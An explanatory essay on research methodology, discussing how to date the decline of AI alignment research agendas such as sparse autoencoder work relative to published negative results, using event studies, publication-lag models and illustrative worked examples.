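# Timing of declines in alignment research agendas relative to published negative results

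## The possible orders of events and what each would suggest

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Researchers work along dozens of lines, some mathematical and some experimental, and the mix changes fast. Gavin, who introduced a 2023 survey of active alignment work on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the active agendas had "changed completely" in five years.

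A published negative result can come before researchers leave an agenda, come after most of them have left, or never appear. The order is one of the few visible clues to why research effort shifts. If researchers tend to leave after negative results, the field seems to respond to evidence. If they tend to leave earlier, or when no negative result is published, they may be responding to funding, fashion or the latest generation of models. The order is only weak evidence, though, as a rough calculation shows.

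### Terms

A research agenda is a line of work larger than one project, pursued by several people or groups who may be united by similar methods, similar aims, or social ties among leaders and collaborators. This definition follows Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which treats an agenda as an abstraction over many papers and organisations. Agendas vary greatly in coherence. Arb Research's example of a very coherent agenda is the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, which tries to find the parts of a neural network that carry out particular computations. Its example of a very loose one is "iterative alignment", the huge and leaderless effort to improve models by correcting their outputs.

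The timing of a decline is easier to interpret when the agenda is coherent. If one team sets the direction, a single decision can end the work, and that decision has a date and often a stated reason. An agenda with no leader shrinks through many separate choices, and it may have no central claim for a negative result to contradict.

A negative result is a finding, empirical or theoretical, that an agenda's method fails at something people expected it to do. *Position* (2024), a paper urging machine learning researchers to publish more such findings, defines them more narrowly as experiments that cannot reject the usual null hypothesis, typically that a method makes no difference. This definition excludes impossibility proofs, which matter for the more mathematical agendas. The paper also distinguishes negative results about new methods from those about existing ones. This section mainly concerns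 existing methods, because a method that nobody has adopted yet cannot lose followers.

A decline is a lasting fall in work on an agenda relative to comparable agendas. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that classifies AI conference papers by subject, puts agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) at 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 and 0.6% in 2025. The 2020 figure may rest on a handful of papers, since that year's percentages would fit a total of only 34, six of them on agent foundations. *Whose Safety?* marks its shares as unstable in any year with fewer than 50 papers. If the 2025 total were a thousand papers, 0.6% would again be six. So in a growing field, an agenda can keep up its output and still lose nearly all of its share, which counts as a decline here but is different from researchers abandoning the agenda.

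An agenda's name can also fall out of use without the work declining. Reward modelling, which trains one model to predict human preferences so that another can learn from its scores, has mostly disappeared as a separate topic in AI safety, but it continues as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard way to train commercial chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field, counts 25 papers matching its search terms for RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Those terms are broad, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the number of papers almost certainly rose.

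An exit is narrower than a decline. It happens when a named team or researcher stops work on an agenda, whether or not the field follows. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team came close to an exit when it published a post whose title announced negative results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and a decision to deprioritise research on them. An SAE rewrites a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, as a small number of active features that people can ideally read. Whether SAE research declined across the field is a separate question, as is whether interpretability, the wider study of what happens inside models, declined. A researcher who gives up SAEs for another way of looking inside a model has left SAE research but still works on interpretability.

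An event study compares activity before and after a dated event, relative to what would have been expected without it. Economists use the method to estimate how an effect unfolds over time. Miller (2023) points out one advantage in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*: the estimates for the period before the event provide a kind of placebo test. If an agenda was already declining relative to its peers before the negative result appeared, publication cannot have caused that part of the decline.

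The remaining two terms are rival explanations for a decline. Evidence-driven updating means changing research direction because of what a finding shows. Herding means changing direction because others have, regardless of the evidence. In their review of herding in financial economics, Devenow and Welch (1996) include the choice of research topic among their everyday examples. They also warn that the term is hard to define precisely, since people who move together may simply have received the same information at about the same time. Herding is not always foolish, since a researcher who leaves because three respected colleagues left may reasonably guess that they know something.

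### Four orders

A decline that follows a published negative result suggests that researchers saw the result and acted on it, as one would hope in a healthy science. But the agenda may have been about to decline anyway, since interest in an AI topic can collapse very quickly. *Paper Espresso* (2026), which tracks the monthly share of papers on different AI topics, found that a topic takes a median of eight months to reach its peak and then loses half its prominence within one month. Some of that drop is probably noise, because the topic's share in its peak month is likely to be unusually high by chance. A topic in this sense is also often smaller than an agenda. Still, if sharp falls are this common, some will follow a negative result by coincidence.

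If the decline comes before the negative result is published, the paper cannot have started it. This order suggests that people left for some other reason and that the paper explained the failure afterward. But researchers may have heard about the failure months earlier, through drafts and conversation, in which case they were still responding to evidence.

Of these cases, a decline with no published negative result most strongly suggests that researchers are following fashion, funding, or a few prominent people rather than evidence. However, machine learning researchers publish few of their failures. *Position* argues that the field reports positive results almost exclusively, and that this distorts its incentives and wastes effort. Several groups might each try a method, find that it does not work, and move on without publishing, so outsiders could not tell that they had responded to evidence.

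A negative result may also be followed by no decline. This could mean that researchers ignore bad news about methods they have invested in. More charitably, it could mean that the result was narrower than the agenda, and that people are repairing the method or putting it to other uses. SAE research partly fits this second explanation. In July 2026, well after the DeepMind post, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) pointed out that SAEs with equal scores on the usual measures can preserve different information about the model, and proposed a training method that accounts for this. The paper is an example of the work that can continue after a negative result, though a single paper cannot show how much SAE work goes on.

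A study that starts from a list of agendas that declined will omit this last case, which can mislead. Suppose there are 40 agendas, and 20 of them receive a published negative result. Five of those 20 later decline, as do five of the 20 with no negative result. Someone who looks only at the ten declines will find that half followed a negative result, and may conclude that such results matter a good deal. But the rate of decline is 25% in both groups, so the results made no visible difference.

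### How far order alone can move a reader

Suppose an agenda has declined and, for simplicity, that the cause was either updating or herding. The chances below are also invented, only to make the reasoning explicit, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Under evidence-driven updating, let the chance that the decline comes after a published negative result be 0.60, the chance that it comes before be 0.25, and the chance that there is no published result be 0.15. The first figure is well short of 1 because news travels early and many failures stay unpublished. Under herding, let the same three chances be 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Even a pure herd will sometimes leave just after a negative result, by luck. A reader who holds some odds between the two explanations should then revise them like this:

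new odds = old odds × (chance of the observed order under updating ÷ chance of it under herding)

Starting from even odds, the results are as follows.

| Order observed | Chance under updating | Chance under herding | New odds, updating to herding | Probability of updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline after the result | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Decline before the result | 0.25 | 0.30 | 5 to 6 | 45% |
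| Decline, no published result | 0.15 | 0.40 | 3 to 8 | 27% |

If a decline follows a negative result, the order that most favours updating, a reader who began at even odds would still give herding a one-in-three chance. One who began at 4 to 1 for herding would still favour it by 2 to 1. A decline before the result is almost uninformative. The absence of any published result shifts the odds most, from even to about 2.7 to 1 for herding. It is also the hardest of the three to establish, because one overlooked workshop paper or blog post would put the agenda in a different row.

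The conclusions also depend on the assumed chances. Suppose that herds often form around a published result, because a well-known negative paper gives everyone a convenient moment to leave. The chances under herding might then be 0.45 for a decline after the result, 0.20 for a decline before it and 0.35 for no result. A decline after the result now favours updating by only 4 to 3. A decline before the result, which had slightly favoured herding, now favours updating by 5 to 4. Two people who agree on every date could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same early decline because they disagree about how herds behave.

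If three agendas each declined after a negative result, and the cases were independent, the original chances would multiply to 8 to 1 for updating. But alignment agendas share funders, employers and often people, and the release of a powerful new model can disrupt several at once, so three such declines may be little better evidence than one. Mixed records are also weak evidence. Ten independent declines, of which five came after a negative result, three came before one and two had none, give about 2.6 to 1, barely better than a single clean case.

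Both explanations can be true of a decline that comes after a negative result. The first few people to leave may have read the result closely, and the next fifty may have left because the first few did.

### What the field has on record

Finding the order for real agendas requires knowing what researchers dropped, when and why. Gavin complained in 2023 that alignment had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that little stopped the field from losing track of what it had already learned. There was no common knowledge of which agendas people had abandoned and why, or which had only changed their names. The 2023 survey covered current work and was not meant to fill that gap. Gavin included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it.

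The 2025 edition lists inactive work under the heading "Graveyard". The list has two entries, compared with roughly 70 agendas in the main review. They are half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and the "science of evals", the study of how to test models well. The list gives no date or reason for either becoming inactive. Arb Research also redraws its categories each year to suit the field, so an agenda that disappears between editions may only have moved to another heading.

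As of December 2026, there appears to be no published event study of alignment agendas. The closest work is *A genealogy of AI safety*, which lists 323 dated events across 18 research directions, from 2005 to June 2026, alongside yearly paper counts. It groups the directions by what became of them. Interpretability and the testing of models for dangerous abilities are rising, reward modelling was absorbed into ordinary practice, and agent foundations faded. This is useful raw material, but knowing that a direction faded does not establish whether a negative result came first. The number of events per direction also partly reflects how hard the compiler looked, and the history presents its explanations of why directions rose or faded as interpretations open to dispute.

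## Choosing the negative result and fixing its public date

A study of timing must start from a negative result with a known public date. Most agendas have had many negative results, reported in papers, forum posts and passing remarks, and a single finding may have appeared in several versions. The researcher must choose among them, and a careless choice can determine the study's conclusion before anyone counts the papers.

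### List the results first

The list of negative results should be complete before anyone looks at how much work the agenda attracted over time, because someone who notices a dip first and then searches for its cause will nearly always find one.

A decline in work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would be easy to blame on a negative result. *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on LessWrong, a forum where a good deal of alignment research first appears, lists at least eight posts from 2024 whose titles report a flaw or raise a doubt. One from March calls SAE errors "pathological", and one from November calls SAEs "highly dataset dependent". If such posts arrived at random at eight a year, the chance of at least one in the three months before any given date would be 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. A dip in SAE papers at almost any time would therefore follow soon after a critical post, even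 if nobody had changed direction because of it.

Accounts written afterwards carry the same risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blog post on interpretability, says that attempts to apply such feature-finding methods usefully mostly failed to beat simpler methods, and that researchers then abandoned the hope of a single master technique. This explanation may well be right, but the writer chose it already knowing that the hope had faded.

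The search should cover a fixed period, use the names of the agenda's methods, and include informal writing. A search of conference proceedings would miss the 2025 post in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind deprioritised SAE research. They described the post as a set of snippets that did not suit a paper. Ideally, whoever compiles the list of negative results has not seen the activity data, and the list covers agendas that thrived as well as those that declined.

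### Grade each result

The entries will be of different kinds, and many will be failed experiments. For example, the title of one of the LessWrong posts, from 5 March 2024, reports that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board features in a model trained on Othello. Other researchers can repeat such a test, though its scope is usually narrow.

A theoretical obstacle is a proof or argument that the method cannot do what people want, at least under certain assumptions. It may apply more broadly than any experimental result. But readers can take a long time to work out what it implies, or whether its assumptions hold in practice, so a slow response does not show that they ignored it.

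Some entries will be statements that the work failed, with no data or argument. They are worth recording because a negative finding probably existed by that date. But nobody can check them, and anyone who leaves an agenda because of one is trusting the speaker. They are therefore poor events to use when trying to distinguish evidence-driven updating from herding.

Within each kind, the grade should depend most on whether the result tests the agenda's central claim, which is also the hardest thing to judge. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on probing, which means training a classifier to detect a chosen concept from a model's activations, and found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods. How much this matters depends on what people wanted SAEs for. In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a follow-up post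 by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, one reader objected that even a perfect SAE might do badly on this test, because some of the chosen concepts could be made up of many features while the SAE probes used only a limited number. The writer of a reply conceded that the results matter little to anyone who wants SAEs only for discovering features nobody had specified, but had hoped SAEs would be useful more broadly and counted the results as bad news.

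*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2025 position paper, uses the same distinction to reconcile the negative results with the positive ones, arguing that SAEs are more promising for finding unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. In June 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team still called SAEs a valuable tool for characterising safety-related behaviour. The team typically starts from transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and looks for the features active in them. The probing experiments did not test this use.

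Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs will eventually serve ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. A grader who accepts this premise will rate the probing result highly, while others will call it a side issue. "Partly" seems the fairest grade, because the experiments tested something supporters expected to work, but an agenda aimed at discovery could survive the failure. Graders should write down the central claim in the agenda's early wording before they read any negative results, so that they don't fit the claim to whatever failed.

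The grader should next check the strength of the baselines, the alternative methods used for comparison. Kantamneni and Engels describe being repeatedly "tricked" by promising results that disappeared once they had built a strong baseline. A comparison with a strong baseline can also be unfair if the researchers tuned the baseline carefully but ran the disputed method without tuning it, so the grader should check how much effort went into each side. Smith and colleagues worried about this after their disappointing results, and retrained their SAEs on chat data to give them a better chance.

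The DeepMind team used a different probing task and also found that SAEs did worse than ordinary probes, which makes it less likely that the finding was an accident of the data. But Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both works and could have overlooked the same problem in each, so the second result should count for less as a replication than one from an unconnected team.

Finally, it matters who reports the failure. Some negative results come from a method's supporters; Kantamneni and Engels, for example, write that they "really wanted SAEs to win". A supporter's negative result deserves more weight as evidence, because supporters have reason to keep trying until the method works, whereas a critic may stop at the first failure. It is also more likely to lead others to follow, because an insider's change of mind impresses people who never read the experiment. A study should therefore report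 the four grades separately instead of publishing only a total.

### Date the first public version

The event is the first public release of the negative finding. Conference dates are easy to find in proceedings, but they can be months late. The sparse-probing work appeared in four versions.

| Version | Date | Days from preprint | Verdict on SAE probes | Apparent fall in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
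| Interim forum post | 1 November 2024 | −114 | Useful | 12.5% |
| Preprint on arXiv | 23 February 2025 | 0 | No consistent advantage | 25% |
| "Takeaways" post | 3 March 2025 | +8 | No consistent advantage | 25% |
| ICML, a machine learning conference | 13–19 July 2025 | +140 | No consistent advantage | 10% |

The right date is 23 February 2025, when the preprint appeared. The interim post came earlier, but it recommended adding SAE probes to a practitioner's toolkit. The takeaways post described the results as "now substantially more negative", but it came about a week after the preprint.

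A program that downloads the interim post today will find a negative result under a date in November 2024, but its authors added that conclusion in February 2025, in a notice at the top. They also shortened the title, which had originally included the question "What is it good for?" and the answer "Absolutely something!" Archived copies and citations from the time can reveal this kind of error. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey from January 2025, lists the post under its original title.

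The choice of event date can greatly change the measured decline. Suppose that an agenda produces 40 papers a month through February 2025 and 30 a month from March onward, an unrealistically quick response. A researcher compares the average for the six months before the event month with the average for the six months after it. If the event is dated to February 2025, the average falls from 40 to 30, or 25%. If it is dated to July 2025, four of the six earlier months already belong to the decline, so the average falls only from 33.3 to 30, or 10%. Worse, most of the fall now looks like a pre-trend, and the researcher may conclude that people were leaving before the negative result was public. If the event is dated to November 2024, three unaffected months enter the later average, and the measured fall shrinks to 12.5%.

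The wrong date can also reverse the order of a negative result and a team's exit. Smith and colleagues published their post on 26 March 2025, 31 days after the preprint they cite among their reasons but 109 days before ICML opened. A study that used the conference date would record the DeepMind team as leaving before a result it cited as a reason for leaving.

More precision than this is seldom necessary. A preprint normally carries its submission date, and the public listing can follow a day or more later, but this matters only for daily counts. For monthly counts, it is best to leave February 2025 out of both averages, as in the example, because 22 of its days came before the preprint's date and six came on or after it. Colleagues who saw drafts will have known about the result earlier, but moving the public date to guess at what they knew would confuse when the result became public with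 when insiders learned of it.

### When results arrive in a series

Few agendas have a single, decisive negative result. SAE research, for example, had the Othello result in March 2024, several further criticisms that year, and the probing paper and the DeepMind post in early 2025. There are three reasonable ways to handle such a series.

Using the first negative result gives the cleanest "before" period, since no earlier negative finding could have affected it, and leaves little room for discretion. However, first results are often obscure or weak. The Othello post came out 355 days before the probing preprint, and if SAE work had dropped in the spring of 2025, few people would have attributed the drop to a post about a game-playing model. An estimate based on the first result measures what happens after negative results begin to appear, which is less specific than the effect of any particular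 finding.

Using the strongest result comes closer to answering what most readers want to know, which is whether researchers respond to good evidence. But the "before" period then includes weaker results. The people most responsive to evidence may have left after those, so the ones who remain will seem stubborn. The choice of result also depends on the grades, which is another reason to settle the grades before looking at activity.

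The third option treats exposure as cumulative, so that each result adds to the pressure in proportion to its grade. Schmidheiny and Siegloch (2019), in *On Event Study Designs and Distributed-Lag Models*, showed that an ordinary event study is numerically identical to a regression on present and past values of a cause, and that it extends naturally to several events of different size and sign. For an agenda, one version would be:

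activity in month t = expected activity + b₀x(t) + b₁x(t−1) + … + b₁₁x(t−11) + b₁₂X(t−12)

Here x(t) is the total grade of the results that appeared in month t, with positive results counted as negative numbers, and X(t−12) is the sum of everything at least 12 months old. Each b is the change in activity per unit of bad news of that age. The last term assumes that the effect stops changing after a year. Economists call this binning, and a later version of the same paper, Schmidheiny and Siegloch (2022), *On Event Studies and Distributed-Lags in Two-Way Fixed Effects Models*, considers it particularly suitable for multiple events. (The change of title is a small dating hazard of its own: a search for the later one would place the work more than three years late.)

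Cumulative exposure fits what the DeepMind team reported about its own decision. Smith and colleagues found their results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own", and did not regard any individual negative result as a strong update. Several failures together, and the shortage of convincing successes, persuaded them. But the method treats five grade 1 results as equal to one grade 5 result, although five minor complaints may change nobody's mind. It also can't assign a date to a shortage of successes.

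When negative results come in a series, some people may also leave after the first while others wait for the second. In *A split-treatment design*, Bonnier (2024) developed a method for effects divided in this way. He warns that standard regressions can give some of these effects negative weight, or attribute part of one event's effect to another, and he proposes restricting which observations are compared.

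For an agenda with as many criticisms as SAE research, cumulative exposure is probably the best main analysis, with the first and strongest negative results as checks. If the two checks put the decline on different sides of the negative result, the study should record the order as unsettled. For example, an SAE decline that began in October 2024 would have come after the Othello result but before the probing paper.

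### When one document announces a finding and an exit

The DeepMind post is the best-known negative document on SAEs, but it is one of the least useful events for timing a decline. It reported new experiments, reviewed other people's failures, announced that a prominent team was moving its effort elsewhere, and speculated that the field had over-invested. A researcher who dropped SAEs that April might have been convinced by the experiments, or might simply have been reacting to DeepMind's change of direction.

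No statistical method can separate the response to the finding from the response to the exit, because both became public at the same moment. Suppose activity then falls by ten papers a month. The finding could account for the whole decline, the exit could account for all of it, or each could account for part, and every split would fit the data equally well. We can measure only the total decline, but we would need the split to distinguish updating from herding.

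The 31 days between the probing preprint and the DeepMind post are too short to study the effect of a negative finding that came without an announced exit from the research agenda. Kantamneni and colleagues needed 114 days to get from the interim post to the preprint, and most projects that people began or abandoned in March would not have affected the publication record until well after the DeepMind post.

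Comparing groups of researchers gives slightly more evidence about whether they were updating or herding. The probing experiments are much more relevant to people who use SAEs to detect known concepts than to those who use them for discovery. If more of the first group left, that would suggest updating. Equal departures would be only weak evidence of herding, because the post also gave general reasons for pessimism about SAEs that a careful reader in either group might have accepted.

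## Dating the decline from publication records

A negative result becomes public on a particular day, but an agenda declines as many researchers privately decide not to start another project, and few announce those decisions. Researchers usually publish papers months after deciding what to work on, so a simple count of papers will date the decline too late. It can even place the decline after a negative result when people had begun to leave well before it.

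### What to count

| Measure | Response to a loss of interest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | Immediate | Mostly invisible until a paper appears |
| Stated exits | Often within weeks | Only prominent teams tend to announce them |
| Forum posts | Weeks to months | A few prolific writers can dominate the count |
| First-time authors | Delayed by the publication lag, then sharp | Sensitive to submission rules and name errors |
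| All preprints | Delayed by the publication lag, then gradual | Old projects keep the total up |
| Conference papers | Several months behind preprints | Acceptance decisions affect the count |

The number of new projects would be the ideal measure of when an agenda declined, because researchers can decide not to start one as soon as they lose faith in the agenda. Papers keep appearing from projects already under way, since someone who has spent a year on a method will usually write it up even after they stop believing in it.

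First-time authors, those whose first paper on the agenda appears in a given month, are a reasonable substitute. Their papers take as long to write as anyone else's, but newcomers have no half-finished code or thesis tying them to the method. Some evidence suggests that the mix of authors can change before the total does, though it comes from a rise rather than a decline. Contaldi (2026) studied monthly submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. In mathematics, the share of papers with a single author began climbing around September 2025, about six months before total submissions began to rise sharply.

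Contaldi also used an identity that would help in describing a decline:

papers = distinct authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

If the number of authors falls, people are leaving the agenda or fewer are joining. If papers per author fall, the same people are doing less work on it, perhaps because they have moved part of their time elsewhere.

Counts of new authors need data that begin well before the period of interest, because everybody is new at the start of a dataset. Two people who share a name will count as one, and this happens more often in larger samples, so Contaldi also compared random subsamples of equal size. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that, from 21 January 2026, first-time submitters to arXiv need an endorsement from an established author in their field, where an institutional email address used to be enough. This rule could cause a drop in newcomers to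 an agenda early that year. Counting only newcomers who had already posted computer science papers on other topics would avoid most of this problem, because the rule exempts them.

Code could in principle date the start of a project directly. Programmers save their work in dated steps called commits, and the first commit in a project's repository is often the earliest surviving trace of it. But most papers have no usable history. *Paper2Code* (2025) found links to code in the abstracts of only 19.5% of papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2024. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) searched the full text of some 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, one of those conferences, and matched repositories to about a third of them. Only 13% of the matched repositories held a substantial record of work from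 before the paper. A search that starts from published papers also misses projects abandoned before publication, a serious gap in a study of decline.

### Deciding which papers belong to the agenda

A keyword search is easy to run and repeat, but it includes irrelevant papers and misses relevant ones. When Arb Research searched arXiv for "alignment", the results included unrelated papers on indexing sequences, while some academics working on the intended topic preferred the word "steerability". A search for "sparse autoencoder" will also count papers that criticise SAEs, so a burst of criticism would look like growth in the months when the study is looking for a decline. It is better to record separately whether each paper develops, uses or criticises the method.

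Renaming is worse, because it can make an agenda appear to decline when its output hasn't changed. Suppose researchers publish a steady 20 papers a month on an agenda and gradually switch to a new name for it over one year. A search for the old name will show a fall from 20 papers a month to zero. Searching for both names over the whole period fixes this if the researcher knows about the new one. Checking what the agenda's earlier authors are now writing, and which new papers cite its founding papers, should reveal names the researcher has missed.

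People can also disagree about whether something is a renaming. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed the *name* "OpenAI Superalignment Team" as inactive, referring to the team OpenAI had set up to build an automated alignment researcher. A reader objected that the team itself was gone. Another commenter, apparently one of the compilers, replied that the agenda was alive in other parts of the community, and the reader agreed. The event was therefore an exit by one team but not a decline of the agenda.

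Having a person read the papers works best in such cases, but it is slow and depends on the reader's knowledge of the field. A language model can sort thousands of abstracts in an afternoon, but someone has to check its work. Arb Research used one to filter links and assign them to agendas for its 2025 review, found systematic omissions, and then went through everything by hand. Errors still got through, and one commenter reported that three of their own group's outputs were listed under invented titles, although the links led to real work.

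Gong and colleagues used a language model to label changes in research code and required it to cite an excerpt as evidence for each label. A program then discarded any excerpt that did not match the stored text exactly. A model that assigns papers to agendas could likewise be required to quote the sentence that supports each assignment.

Even a fairly accurate classifier will distort the trend if its accuracy changes over time. Suppose it identifies 90% of an agenda's papers in 2023 but only 70% in 2025 because the vocabulary has changed. If the true number stays at 100 a year, the count drops from 90 to 70, an apparent decline of 22%. To address this, researchers can run one version of the classifier on all years, check a sample from each year by hand, and correct for the papers it missed.

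### The shallow reviews as a data source

The annual shallow reviews are one possible source for tracking which agendas grew and which shrank, by counting each agenda's links in each edition. The first, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, is the 2023 survey that Gavin introduced. It contains about 200 links, while the 2024 edition has about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800, so an agenda's raw counts may not be comparable from year to year.

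Arb Research explains the latest jump, from 300 links to 800, by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown." Most of the increase must come from looking harder, because the team estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. That growth would have added 60 links, or 12% of the 500 extra.

The more thorough search in 2025 probably did not benefit every agenda equally. In 2024 the compilers scraped some papers from arXiv and conferences, and reviewed the top 100 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of alignment. They described their inclusion criterion as "vibes". For 2025 they collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 researchers, and all posts from the Alignment Forum and the AI section of LessWrong. Agendas that publish mainly on arXiv may have gained most. Suppose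 an agenda whose members mostly write forum posts went from 12 links to 16. Its share of the list would fall from 4% to 2%, even though it had produced a third more work.

Arb Research has changed both its categories and how it sorts work into them. The 2023 review put each piece of work in one cluster, but the 2025 review allows the same work to appear in several, so adding up the 2025 agendas counts some papers more than once. For 2025 the team also tried using AI to generate categories from the papers, but the results were not very good.

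An agenda can also drop off the list while work on it continues. After the 2024 edition came out, a researcher on "social-instinct AGI" commented that it omitted this work, which the 2023 edition had included. The compilers then restored the section. Without that comment, someone comparing the two lists might have concluded that work on the agenda had stopped. The compilers also use only public information and mostly ignore private documents and chat servers, where researchers on a small agenda may hold much of their discussion.

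These lists can still help in estimating how much work a search has missed. The method is the one ecologists use to count fish by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. For each year, run the same fixed search for an agenda's papers, then see how many of them the review also lists:

estimated total = papers in the review × papers in the search ÷ papers in both

Suppose that in 2024 the review lists 15 papers on an agenda, the search finds 50, and 10 are in both, which gives an estimated total of 75. In 2025 the review lists 40, the search finds 40, and 32 are in both, which gives an estimate of 50. The review's count has almost tripled, while the estimated total has fallen by a third.

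The formula assumes that the two sources find papers independently. Both are more likely to include well-known papers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The trend may still be accurate if this bias stays about the same from year to year. The reviews are probably most useful as lists of names, authors and starting papers for a new search that applies one set of categories to every year. That search should also record each paper's date, because annual totals, including those in a survey of SAE research, are too coarse to order events a few months apart.

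### How publication lag can reverse the order

Suppose now that the classification is perfect and the only difficulty is publication lag. Researchers start 20 projects a month on an agenda until month 0, when they lose interest and begin starting 10. A quarter of projects appear as papers after three months, half after six and a quarter after nine. The number of papers in month t is then:

papers(t) = ¼ × starts(t−3) + ½ × starts(t−6) + ¼ × starts(t−9)

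In month 3, for example, only the quickest projects come from the period of lower interest, so the count is ¼ × 10 + ½ × 20 + ¼ × 20 = 17.5.

| Month | Projects started per month | Papers per month | Share of the fall in papers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| 0 to 2 | 10 | 20 | 0% |
| 3 to 5 | 10 | 17.5 | 25% |
| 6 to 8 | 10 | 12.5 | 75% |
| 9 onward | 10 | 10 | 100% |

Suppose the researchers behind a decline change direction in month 0, and someone publishes a negative result in month 4. Three quarters of the fall in papers comes after month 4, so the result seems to precede most of the decline. A researcher who compares the six months on either side of month 4 will find that papers fell from an average of 19.6 a month to 12.5, or 36%, and may attribute the whole drop to the negative result.

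Looking for a pre-trend would not help much. The only drop before the result is in month 3, when the count is 2.5 below normal. That is too small to notice, because monthly counts of around 20 usually vary by four or five by chance.

With the same lags, a decline is easier to see in papers by first-time authors than in the total. Suppose first-time authors write 8 of the 20 monthly papers and start half as many projects from month 0, while established authors start projects at their usual rate for another year. By month 6, papers by first-time authors have fallen 38%, from 8 to 5, while the total has fallen only 15%, from 20 to 17.

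### Working backwards to project starts

The simplest correction is to shift the whole series of papers earlier by the typical lag. In the example, the lag is six months, so the shift correctly moves the middle of the fall from month 6 to month 0. However, the series then starts to fall in month −3, before anyone had changed direction, so this correction can date the middle of a decline but not its beginning.

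With exact data one could recover the starts by rearranging the formula:

starts(t) = 4 × papers(t+3) − 2 × starts(t−3) − starts(t−6)

For month 0 this gives 4 × 17.5 − 2 × 20 − 20 = 10, which is correct. But real counts are noisy, and the formula magnifies the noise. One extra paper in a single month raises the estimate of starts three months earlier by 4, then changes the estimates at successive three-month intervals by −8, +12 and −16. Some estimates of the number of projects started will soon be negative.

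A safer method is to work forwards from project starts to papers. This means assuming a simple history of starts, such as a single drop on a given date, calculating how many papers it would produce, and comparing the result with the record for each candidate date. In the example, a drop at month 0 implies 130 papers over months 3 to 12, while a drop at month 4, when the negative result came out, implies 170. Totals of this size vary by about 12 through chance, so the right date would usually fit the data better.

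For an agenda a fifth of the size, the two totals would be 26 and 34, with chance variation of five or six, so the record would often be too noisy to tell them apart. Many alignment agendas are this small or smaller. The method is also slow, because only a quarter of the fall is visible by month 5. In December 2026, paper counts provide little evidence about the response to a negative result published that autumn.

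### How long the lag is

No one appears to have directly measured how long alignment projects take to reach their first public version. The nearest figures come from *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025), which measured how long the code repositories behind scientific articles were active. About nine in ten of the articles came from Papers with Code, a site that linked papers, mainly in machine learning, to their code.

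| Days of activity in the repository | Preprints | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter lasted no longer than | 6 | 19 |
| Median | 53 | 114 |
| Three quarters lasted no longer than | 138 | 269 |
| Nine tenths lasted no longer than | 285 | 487 |

These figures are only a rough guide to publication lag. Some are too long, because Brown and colleagues included repositories with activity up to 90 days after publication. Others are too short, because people read and plan before writing code, and some copy finished code into a new repository just before publishing. These "code dumps", as Brown and colleagues call them, probably explain why a quarter of the preprint repositories were active for six days or less.

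Late uploads also seem common at NeurIPS. Gong and colleagues had roughly 2,350 repositories with enough commits from before the paper to examine. In 1,262 of them, the first commit came less than 30 days before the paper appeared on arXiv. Few NeurIPS projects can have gone from idea to paper in a month, so many of these repositories were probably uploaded well after the work began.

A repository's creation date can also mislead. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) points out that a new GitHub repository can contain older commits imported from elsewhere. This may be why one preprint in the data from Brown and colleagues has a duration of −931 days. The date of the first commit is a better measure, though earlier commits will be missing if the code was uploaded all at once without its history.

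The choice of lag can determine whether the decline is dated before or after the negative result. In the worked example, the negative result appears in month 4, and half of the fall in papers has happened by month 6. Moving the decline back by 53 days, the median lag for preprints, dates it just after the result, while moving it back by 114 days, the median for research articles, dates it almost two months before. For preprints, the true lag is probably well above 53 days, but nobody knows by how much. Asking 30 authors when they began their projects would probably improve the study more than any refinement of the statistics.

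The lag may also be changing. Contaldi had an AI agent do the analysis and write the first draft of the arXiv study, and reports that this took 3.75 hours instead of the week or more that conventional work would have taken. Faster projects can create a false decline. Suppose researchers always start 20 projects a month, and the lag drops from six months to three for projects begun from month 0 onward. In months 3, 4 and 5, the last slow projects and the first fast ones appear together, making 40 papers a month. In month 6 the count returns to 20, and the agenda seems to have lost half its activity.

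Publication delays are much longer in fields that rely on journals. *Scientific Utopia* (Nosek and Bar-Anan, 2012) reports an average of 677 days between first submission and print for 39 of Brian Nosek's psychology articles.

### Deadlines and changes of rule

Machine learning papers come out in clusters because researchers finish them for conference deadlines and often post them at about the same time. If nearly all of an agenda's papers came out around three deadlines a year, a loss of interest between two deadlines would not show in the publication record until the next one or later. Monthly counts would then date the decline no more precisely than counts taken every four months.

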